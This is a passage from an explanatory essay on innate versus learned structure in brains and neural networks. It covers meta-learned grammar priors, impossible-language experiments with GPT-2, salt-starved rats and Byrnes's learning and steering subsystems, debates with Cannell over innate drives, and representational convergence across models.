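An innate bias towards human grammar could exist without any innate rules. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths published a way to give a neural network such a bias. They wanted to combine the strengths of Bayesian models and neural networks. A Bayesian model can learn a pattern from a few examples because its designers give it a strong prior, but it is slow and hard to apply to real language. Neural networks can handle real language but start with a weak prior.

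McCoy and Griffiths first wrote the prior as a procedure for generating artificial languages, in which simpler languages were more likely. In one such language, every string is a number of A's followed by the same number of B's. They drew a language at random, let the network learn from some of its strings, and measured how well it handled others. They then adjusted the connection strengths from which the network had started, so that it would learn better next time, and repeated this with many more languages. In effect, they looked for the starting strengths θ that minimise

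average over languages ℓ of E(learn(θ, Dℓ), ℓ)

where Dℓ is a small sample of strings from language ℓ, learn(θ, Dℓ) is the network after it has learned from them, and E is its error on the rest of the language.

The resulting network could learn a new artificial language from few examples, about as well as the Bayesian model. It took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model sometimes took days. The network was also slightly better than an ordinary one at learning English from several million words of speech to children.

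The method resembles Shuvaev and colleagues' genomic bottleneck, in which earlier training also stood in for evolution. But Shuvaev's networks started out able to do a task, while McCoy and Griffiths's network started out able to learn one quickly. No single connection in it contains a rule of grammar. Nativists could say that evolution did something similar to the human brain, and Cannell could call the result a prior in a universal learner. McCoy and Griffiths did not compress the network's starting connection strengths, so it remains uncertain whether a genome could store such a prior. The small improvement in English also suggests that a bias towards simple artificial patterns is only part of what children have.

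Other researchers have tried simpler versions. Charpentier and colleagues describe a model that first learned artificial languages and then adapted to real text, with only a small number of its parameters trained in the second step. It did better on tests of word forms and grammar than a model with all its parameters trained. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) presents an entry that learned from structural data before it learned English, Dutch and Chinese.

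### Languages that no child could learn

If people have Universal Grammar, some languages should be impossible for a child to learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, we can learn nothing about the human capacity for language by studying the models.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on BabyLM's English text and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words at random or by a fixed rule, and in others they reversed part of each sentence. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, a rule that requires counting. They measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next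 word. The models learned ordinary English best and the randomly shuffled versions worst. The milder changes made less difference.

The random shuffles are weak evidence of a human-like bias, because they destroy information that any learner would need. Rules that keep the information but arrange it unnaturally make a better test. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models learned several of these languages easily, and argues that this disqualifies them as models of human learning. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the counting rule was compared with the wrong alternative. In the ordinary version, the marker came directly after the verb, so neither version required the model to recognise phrases, the subject of Chomsky's argument.

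Later experiments used more languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, though the difference was smaller for some versions that shuffled only nearby words. But taken as groups, the real languages were not easier to learn than the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models often learned the impossible version better. How easily they learned a version depended more on the original language than on whether the version was possible. By contrast, the experiments in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) support Kallini and colleagues.

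These results suggest that the models do have a bias, probably towards patterns among nearby words. The languages this bias favours seem to overlap with human languages but not to have the same limits. We know less about those limits than people in this debate assume, since nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary. It adds that the evidence from people is narrow, mainly reduced activity in the brain's language networks when people process impossible structures.

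### A new language in Nicaragua

Deaf children in Nicaragua provide some of the best evidence that children can create grammar that their experience does not contain. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other and communicated through gestures they had improvised with their families. In 1977 a school in Managua began bringing deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children combined their gestures into a shared set of signs. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned these signs and made them more systematic.

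In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked 30 signers who had joined the signing community at different times to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The earliest signers mostly showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing Spanish speakers did when they gestured. Those who joined later more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs depict the event less directly, but signers can reuse them in other sentences. Senghas and Marie Coppola had already found that later signers who started young were also the most consistent in using locations in space to show which signs referred to the same person.

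These children ended up with structure that was mostly missing from what they saw. Since it was not in their initial D, in the notation used earlier, it must have come from P, U or L, or from the way the children used signs with each other. By contrast, almost all the text a language model learns from already has a complete grammar.

The structure need not have come from Universal Grammar. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught adults invented words for moving coloured shapes, then taught the next participants the words the previous ones had produced. After several rounds in which the researchers filtered out ambiguous words, the words had developed separate parts for features such as colour and movement. Limited memory and the need to be understood may be enough to produce reusable parts. But the adults already had a language and could have borrowed the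 idea of reusable parts from it.

Neural networks are less inclined to invent structured language than the deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues let pairs of networks invent signals to solve a task together. The networks succeeded, but they developed reusable parts only when the experimenters restricted their vocabulary and memory. The Nicaraguan children seem to have had some bias towards structure that networks lack by default. We can't tell from these experiments whether that bias is specific to language.

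### Symbols that nobody built in

Some nativists also hold that a mind needs innate symbols, and rules for combining them, before it can use grammar. Neural networks seem unsuited to combining symbols by rules, because they represent a sentence as a long list of numbers. If a network just added together the numbers for each word, it would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" in the same way.

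McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks avoid this problem by learning to combine each word with its role in the sentence, such as subject or object. They describe the resulting representation with the formula

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list of numbers for a word and rᵢ the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. W and b convert the total into the format that the network uses.

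They fitted this formula to several kinds of network, including seven large language models, then replaced the networks' own representations with the ones it produced, which hardly changed the networks' behaviour. They also edited the representations of single parts of a sentence. While GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was processing "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the numbers for "clever" describing the object and added those for "clever" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the spy was the clever one. Across 31 types of edit, including edits to arithmetic and computer code, this worked about 90% of the time.

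These networks developed symbolic structure without having it built in, so it does not have to be innate. But McCoy and colleagues note that the structure may depend on training data from people, who may themselves think in symbols. They add that language models receive orders of magnitude more language than children do, so a learner with a child's amount of data might still need a predisposition towards symbols. Networks also often fail when a familiar word appears in a new position. A network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever the subject may make mistakes when it is the object. More data would hide this weakness, because fewer combinations would be new.

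### Grammar, algorithm or experience

The ratio of 540,000 to one is poor evidence for innate grammar, since models learn most of the common grammatical patterns from a tiny fraction of that text. The failure on questions is better evidence, because it persists when a model is trained on as many words as a five-year-old has heard. It shows that GPT-2's prior and learning algorithm together are less suited to grammar than a child's, but not which of the two causes the failure.

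Some evidence suggests that better general methods would close part of the gap. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million. GPT-BERT also used different text, so its method may not account for all of the improvement. Nobody has yet shown that such improvements extend to the rare constructions. The effect of richer experience is harder to judge because no model has had anything like a child's experience. It would probably help more with learning what words mean than with learning where "is" goes in a question.

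The most likely explanation is that children start with a stronger bias towards nested, reusable structure than current networks do. This bias could be specific to language, as Chomsky thinks, or it could be part of a general learner that also uses it to plan or to understand other people's actions. The difference may matter less for AGI than for linguistics. Builders can make up for a weaker bias if they have enough human text, so a machine could end up with much the same grammar as a person despite learning it in a way that no child could.

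## Innate drives: salt-starved rats and the cell types of the hypothalamus

Children's grammar and chicks' expectations about hidden objects are candidates for innate knowledge. Drives are a different kind of innate content, and both sides of the debate accept that people have some but disagree about how many. An experiment with rats and salt shows that a drive that comes from the genome can apply to things an animal only learns about later, though it is not obvious how.

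Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever predicted a disgusting taste. The lever came out of the wall with a sound and withdrew after eight seconds. A tube then released water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

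None of the rats had ever been seriously short of salt. One night the experimenters injected them with two drugs that produce the body's signals of a severe shortage, and the next day presented the levers again without any water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their response to the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

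Later that day the experimenters again released the salty water after the lever, and the rats made the tongue and paw movements they normally made for sugar. This pleasant experience did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. Five days later, once the rats had regained their sodium, the lever was partly repulsive again, although they had drunk only weaker salt water in the meantime. Judging by the reported statistics, there were only about a dozen rats, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it.

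### What ordinary reward learning predicts

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value V of a cue from the rewards that have followed it. After each experience they update the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward that followed the cue, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate changes. During training, every reward after the salt lever was negative, so V became negative. The injections gave the rats no new experience of the lever or of salt, so V should have stayed the same and the rats should have kept away from the lever. They would have started to approach it only after it had been paired several times with salt that tasted good.

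Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's value when the cue reappears, by combining what the animal has learned with the current state of its body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that hunger makes food cues more attractive in the same way that it makes food taste better.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar earlier experiments, in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they became short of sodium for the first time, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid and drank it, even though it no longer contained salt. The lever experiment extended this finding to a cue that the rats had avoided and could not eat or drink.

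### A learned prediction and an innate response

Byrnes offers an explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). During training, the parts of the brain that learn came to predict salt whenever the lever appeared, and the injections did not change this prediction. They changed the response to it from innate circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the body, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. A simplified formula shows the division of labour:

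motivation = w(sodium level) × p(salt, given the cue)

The rat learns p, while the genome specifies w, which is negative when the body has enough sodium and positive when it has too little. Suppose training brings p close to 1 for the salt lever and leaves it at 0 for the other two. If w goes from −1 to +1, the salt lever goes from repulsive to attractive at once, and the others are unaffected. In the notation used earlier, the rats' experience (D) taught them that the lever came before salt, and their reward function (U) already made salt good when sodium was low.

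Recordings of dopamine cells, whose activity rises with unexpected reward, support part of this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste pushed their activity below its resting level in normal rats. In rats short of sodium it produced peaks even larger than those for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such changes by rewarding an agent for bringing its body closer to a set level. In its simplest form, the idea is

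r = |h* − h(before)| − |h* − h(after)|

where h is the body's sodium and h* is the level it should have. If h* is 100 and a mouthful adds 5, a rat at 80 gets a reward of +5 and a rat at 100 gets −5. This explains why salt becomes pleasant to eat, but the rats approached the lever before they had eaten any. The drive must therefore also respond to a prediction of salt.

A planner that could apply its own reward function to imagined outcomes would also have gone to the lever. Byrnes considers this possibility in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an earlier attempt that he now regards as outdated in many details. He doubts that a brain could do this, because the real reward depends on hormones, thousands of receptors and several brain regions, and an animal cannot run all of these for an imagined outcome. On his account, the rat needs only a learned signal that salt is coming and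 an innate circuit that receives it.

The rats gnawed the lever even though doing so had never produced any salt. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuits respond to the prediction of something good by encouraging whatever the animal is attending to. In nature this usually works, since a rat normally gets salt water in its mouth by drinking it. In the experiment the rats were attending to the lever, so the drive motivated them to go for it without supplying a sensible plan for getting salt.

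### Thirsty rats that did not press for a drink

An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict this one. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. The rats seem to have needed that experience to learn that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

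Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how soon the drink arrived. Salt water came as soon as the salt lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of particular bodily events, such as a taste or nausea, fade quickly with delay and distraction. A general estimate of how well a plan has worked extends over many more steps, but it reflects thirst only if the animal has learned that thirst matters.

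The rats' behavior at the flap provides some evidence for this. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they rarely went on to open the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. He set out cheerfully for more watermelon the next morning and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

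In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and sealed the doors. The shortage affected how much the rats pressed the lever, but both groups pressed it equally often. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the cage was enough to make the rats faintly expect salt, which made them keener to do something but didn't direct them to the right action.

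Byrnes admits that the rats in the lever experiment might have learned from ordinary life that salt is good when they are short of sodium, since laboratory food is slightly salty and they may have been slightly short now and then. Something similar may have happened in experiments with weaker sugar water. Thirsty rats pressed the lever for it without special training, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty. For salt, Byrnes thinks an innate circuit is the better explanation. The size of the effect supports him, since a few slightly salty meals would have to outweigh at least 50 disgusting mouthfuls.

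Even if the drive is innate, experience can adjust it. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found that drinking very salty water for one day changed how much rats liked salt afterwards.

### Learning and steering subsystems

The salt experiment illustrates Byrnes's proposed compromise between universal learning and evolved modularity. In *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering*, part of an online series he revised in 2026, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum (which helps select actions) and cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement), and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.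 The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", the part of a program that handles specific requirements one by one, such as which form to attach to a California tax return. The brain's equivalents include rules for vomiting, getting goosebumps in the cold, and seeking food while slowing growth when food is short. The steering subsystem can carry out some of these rules by itself, and it also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses these signals to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

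This division also gives a reason for the brain to process the same sights twice. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird of prey, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from such shapes. The genome could not connect this response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own way of representing sights, and the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will represent a diving bird. The mouse instead detects the shape with the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem with its own visual input.

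Such a detector is a small piece of innate domain knowledge, so Byrnes partly agrees with Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker that evolution supplies more than motives and learning rules. But his detectors are much cruder than the faculties on Pinker's list. He guesses that Pinker would explain the salt-starved rats with innate modules for diet, navigation and three-dimensional space. He replies that an adult rat's brain might well contain something like these modules, but as parts of its trained model. The experiment cannot show whether they are innate or learned, because the rats were adults that had already learned their way around the cage.

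Byrnes thinks intelligence depends mostly on the size of the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, takes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in some parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. These figures are suggestive, but with only six animals we can't separate the effect of this proportion from that of total brain size, and the figures don't show that all of this tissue learns from scratch.

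### Cell types in the mouse brain

Newer evidence for the division comes from maps of the mouse brain that several groups published in 2023. The researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and sorted the cells into types. They found the most variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had long expected to find the most variety in the cortex, and one estimate in 2004 was that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

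Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that Byrnes's two subsystems explain this pattern. In the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, different areas consist largely of the same cell types, with modest local variations. Most of the small clusters of cells that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem have distinctive types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the relationship between the number of neurons in a region, N, and the number of neuron types, T, as a power law:

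T = c × Nᵃ

In the learning subsystem, the number of cell types increases less than proportionally with the number of neurons (a is less than 1). In the steering subsystem, to which they also assign the pallidum, it increases more than proportionally (a is greater than 1). Their text and captions don't give values for a. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 3 times as many types if a were 0.5, and about 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

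The proposed reason is that learning and steering require different kinds of circuitry. A learner can store more if it has more copies of the same parts, as an artificial network can if it has more connections. Chen and Macosko point out that the human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years, and attribute this to extra cells of existing types. Reflexes are harder to build by copying because they have less circuitry in common. To swallow, an animal must use dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinate them with its breathing, and almost none of that circuitry would help it vomit or keep warm.

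This fits the earlier point that a small genome can specify repeated parts. But the paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and it is not independent support for Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping while they wrote. The cell maps came from separate work, so the variety of cell types is better established than the explanation for it.

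Chen and Macosko go further and call the steering subsystem the animal's reward function. This is an interpretation, because we can't tell from a cell's type whether it takes part in reward. The retina, as they mention, also has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, but it processes light. Many cell types may be a sign of specialised innate circuits in general, including those for breathing and swallowing, so we can't count drives by counting cell types.

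The thalamus does not fit the scheme neatly either. Byrnes groups it with the cortex as part of the machinery for learning, but Chen and Macosko list it among the regions with the most cell types and do not assign it to either subsystem. They also compared regions of the mouse brain, so their results do not directly show how the number of types changes when a region grows over evolutionary time, or how many types people have.

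Experiments that activate particular cells are better evidence that the steering subsystem produces drives. In rodents, researchers have found groups of cells whose activation causes thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness. Chen and Macosko also cite patients who felt sudden despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus with electrodes. These cases suggest that innate circuits in the hypothalamus contribute to more than hunger and thirst. However, the human cases are few, and a current in one place can affect fibres that lead elsewhere, so they do not prove that the circuits for shame are in the hypothalamus.

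### How a drive finds a learned concept

The taste of salt is easy for the genome to identify because particular receptors on the tongue detect it. Other drives, such as attraction to another person, concern things that have no receptor. The cells that represent people are in the cortex, and their position and meaning depend on what the cortex has learned. The steering subsystem has no direct access to these concepts, so it needs some way to find them.

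Cannell calls his solution "correlation-guided proxy matching", in a passage that *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* quotes. It works in three steps. First, the genome builds a crude detector in the older parts of the brain, for instance one that responds to roughly human shapes and to symmetry. Second, the cortex learns a much better concept of a person from experience. Third, the crude detector and some of the cells for the learned concept tend to be active at the same moments, and the brain uses this correlation to connect the drive to those cells. If d is the detector's activity over time and cᵢ is the activity of the i-th learned signal, the drive attaches to the signal for which

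correlation(d, cᵢ)

is highest. From then on the drive can respond to the learned concept, which also recognises people in cases where the crude detector would fail.

Byrnes thinks this is broadly right, and his account of the salt experiment has a similar structure. In that account, the tongue supplies the innate signal, and the brain learns which of its other signals predict it. The sight of the lever was one of these, so the salt drive could respond to a lever even though the rat genome contains nothing about levers. But the rats had an accurate signal to learn from, since the tongue reliably distinguishes salt from other things. With a crude detector, what an animal learns depends much more on what it happens to experience.

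Byrnes cites evidence that the human superior colliculus acts as a crude face detector, responding to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. When a newborn sees this pattern, it is usually a face. Sugita's monkeys may have had a similar detector. Together with normal experience, it could attach a social drive to the much richer concept of a face that the cortex develops.

The same mechanism could also attach a drive to the wrong thing. The chicks in Wood's chambers became attached to a virtual object on a screen because there was no hen to follow. Imprinting may or may not use Cannell's mechanism, but it shows that experience can determine what an innate drive is directed at. Two learners with the same drives could therefore want different things if they grew up in different surroundings.

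Cannell and Byrnes both present proxy matching as a hypothesis. It explains how a small genome could influence what people want in a world of learned concepts, but nobody has followed the whole process in a brain, from the crude detector to the adult motive. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how many such detectors people have.

### Few drives or many

Cannell thinks that most human motives develop from a small number of general ones. He mentions curiosity, which he describes as the value of information, and empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. In a world where every action has a certain result, researchers can measure empowerment as

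log₂(number of different situations the agent can reach within n steps)

A prisoner who can reach only 4 situations has 2 bits of empowerment. A key that opens the way to 60 more raises this to 6 bits. Health, money, skills and friends all tend to increase empowerment, so a person who wanted empowerment would want them too.

| Motive | Cannell | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Innate | Innate |
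| Sexual attraction | Innate, through crude detectors | Innate, through crude detectors |
| Altruism | Rests on innate social instincts, perhaps only a few | Rests on innate social instincts, perhaps dozens |
| Status | Learned very early, because it is empowering | Innate |
| Pleasant landscapes | A result of curiosity | Partly innate |

Cannell's argument about status starts with infants, who have to learn even to control their own limbs. He thinks they do this with a general learning signal that favours control over anything important. Parents also strongly affect an infant's world, and they act on what they believe and want. The signal favours control over the hidden causes of a parent's behaviour as well as those of a limb's position, so the child learns to influence both. Seeking a good reputation is a later form of this learned influence over other people.

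Byrnes objects that infants cannot work out which actions will give them more options, and that adults often can't either. A quick temper may protect a man by teaching others not to cross him, but he gets angry by temperament, not because he has calculated the benefit. Byrnes therefore thinks evolution supplied many separate drives that together approximate a desire for empowerment. Fear of heights is one, since a bad fall would take away most of a person's options. He adds that empowerment differs from reproductive success when it comes to sex and raising children, so evolution could not have relied on it alone.

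Cannell could reply that an infant does not need to calculate anything, any more than it needs to know mechanics to learn to reach. This is a fair answer for skills that the infant can practise thousands of times in safety, but it works less well when mistakes are rare and fatal, or when the benefit is invisible, as it was for the salt-starved rats. A rat with only a general desire for options would have to discover that salt relieved its condition, but these rats approached the lever before they had tried any salt while deprived of it.

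This does not refute Cannell, who accepts innate tastes and fears. An innate drive for salt is also much easier to demonstrate than one for status, because experimenters can keep a rat from ever being short of sodium but can't raise a child for whom the good opinion of others makes no difference. The cells that produce a state like loneliness in rodents are evidence that at least one social motive has its own innate circuit. But wanting company differs from wanting status, and a child might still learn to want status from experience.

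Byrnes and Cannell also disagree less than it first appears. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of a human's reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about 5 separate social reactions, while he himself expects about 30, though neither number comes from a measurement.

### An argument about landscapes

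The argument about scenery shows why it is hard to tell innate preferences from learned ones. Byrnes quotes Wikipedia's summary of studies in which young children from several countries, shown standard photographs of landscapes, preferred savannas with trees, where much of human evolution took place. People also tend to like water, trees that look easy to climb, and paths that curve out of sight. A survey of taste in art across many nations found similar preferences, but the people who ran it thought the worldwide trade in Western calendars might explain them.

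Byrnes thinks that taste in landscapes probably has an evolutionary explanation. An animal in the wrong place may freeze, drown or meet a predator, and often gets no second chance, so a built-in liking for certain sights would help it choose a good place from the start. Cannell thinks this explanation is probably false, because curiosity accounts for nearly everything about taste in landscapes. A view of a river changes with the light and the weather, and suggests somewhere to explore. Byrnes answers that someone who has had the same view for three years learns almost nothing from it but may still enjoy it.

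Cannell and Byrnes were partly arguing about different claims. Cannell was rejecting an innate preference for water and trees as such, and Byrnes rejects that too. Byrnes thinks people enjoy scenes for which some simple function of the image, F, has a high value. F must be too simple to recognise a tree, because the superior colliculus processes images at low resolution and a good tree detector would be a lot to specify with about 25,000 genes.

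This makes the claim more plausible but also harder to test. Byrnes does not know what F is, and he thinks an abstract painting might happen to score highly on it. An explanation based on curiosity is almost as flexible, since how informative a view is depends on what the viewer already knows and wants. People also hang pictures to impress visitors or remember a holiday. The photographs are better evidence than the paintings, but even young children have already seen many landscapes and pictures of them.

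Experiments that control what a young animal sees could be more informative. Byrnes gives the example of a small camouflaged animal that prefers to stand on a matching background, and Cannell was at least willing to consider that such a preference could be innate. If animals raised on plain surfaces chose the right background on first seeing it, neither curiosity nor learned empowerment would explain the choice very well. That result would show that evolution can build such preferences, but not that human taste in scenery is one of them.

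### Drives that a machine would need

An AGI would need only some of these drives. Byrnes thinks it must have something like curiosity early in training, because a learner that never explores will not learn enough to become intelligent. Later it could seek information because it had learned that information is useful. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since a curious machine could spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suspects an AGI would also need something to direct its attention to people, language or technology, as newborns' brains direct their attention to faces and speech. Choosing suitable training data could have much the same effect.

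Intelligence does not seem to require thirst or a taste for salt, and a machine without a body has no sodium level to maintain. The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman play by learning from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Byrnes expects AGI builders to be just as free to choose its reward, and they might reward it for inventing a better solar cell or increasing a company's bank balance.

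If Cannell is right about status, a machine built with only curiosity and a desire for options might, by learning among people, come to care about its reputation much as a child does, even if nobody planned it. If Byrnes is right, the machine might still seek a good reputation to serve some other goal, but it would not want people's respect for its own sake unless its builders or its training data had given it something like the human drive.

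## Large language models: learners trained on human culture

Cannell expected general learners trained on our data to develop minds that differ from ours and from each other roughly as people's minds do. A machine that came to care about its reputation by learning among people would be one example. Language models make this prediction testable because they learn mostly from what people have said. In the 2023 discussion of Thane Ruthenis's essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Cannell claimed that events had already proved him right. He said earlier writers on AI risk had not seriously considered that engineers would train huge networks "to literally replicate human thoughts".

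Language models only partly meet his conditions. They are trained on human data, but they have no human body, and their learning algorithm and reward function differ from ours. A model could also share our concepts but choose differently, or choose as we do without having our motives.

### What text contains

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) explains why text might be enough to teach a network human concepts. A language stores abstractions that its speakers worked out over many generations. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them easily. People who never learn them struggle with exact quantities, even when everyone around them can count. To predict text well, a network has to learn much of the structure behind it, such as which colours look alike and which events cause others.

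Lupyan and colleagues think language does something similar for people. Deaf children who have not been exposed to a conventional sign language have difficulty reasoning about space and working out what others think. Some adults who lose language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Cannell goes further and attributes everything distinctive about human intelligence to culture. He says a human brain raised by animals would give you "a smart animal".

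If this is right, language models learn from the same source that makes human minds distinctive. The direct test would compare networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without it would struggle with analogies and with understanding people's thoughts.

### One picture of the world or many

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can't directly compare lists from two networks, but they can check whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on text, images or sound converge on a single statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of an ideal reality.

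They tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision networks processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. For each picture they listed the ten others that the vision network treated as most similar, made the same list for its caption, and calculated

score = average of (number of items on both lists ÷ 10)

Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16, which means one or two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the top score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

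They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners would converge in an idealised world. These learners represent two things as similar according to how often they occur together:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

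Suppose that lemons and the colour yellow each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear together in 0.5%. The ratio inside the brackets is 50, whether a learner gets its counts from photographs or from perfect descriptions of them. Real descriptions are imperfect, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words cannot fully convey a solar eclipse and that a picture cannot easily express a belief in free speech. But the idea works quite well for colour. Models trained on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs.

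Later work found less convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they represent each input with more numbers and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairings of two networks' layers. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Better models therefore agree more on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons like this change both the scale of the structure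 and the kind of relationship measured at the same time.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million pictures, and the score for one pair, a vision network and a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Agreement between two vision networks held up in a similarly enlarged set. With so many pictures to choose from, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Text and image models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

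### Networks that share our surroundings

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the agreement. It proposes that two systems develop similar representations only to the extent that they have similar senses, goals, data and limits. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, and a bee with more brain capacity would still not have human representations.

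Today's networks share most of these with us. People took the photographs, chose the scenes and named the categories, and engineers borrowed parts of the architecture from the brain. Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers have found one cluster of similar systems and do not yet know whether it extends beyond a human Umwelt. They suggest testing this by training networks on much less familiar material, such as smells and echoes. Huh and colleagues had already listed researchers' preference for humanlike AI as a possible cause of the convergence.

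If there is one best representation, differences between systems are errors that should shrink as the systems improve, but Bosch and colleagues think many of these differences are adaptations. They point out that standard vision networks rely more on texture than people do, and that better performance does not always make a network more like a brain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions Huh and colleagues' philosophical step from similar representations to one underlying reality, since the similarity could reflect accidental correlations.

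Cannell's prediction does not depend on the Platonic hypothesis. His conditions about data and body are close to what Bosch and colleagues say. The evidence supports him on broad concepts, but it comes from networks trained on human material.

### A workspace nobody designed

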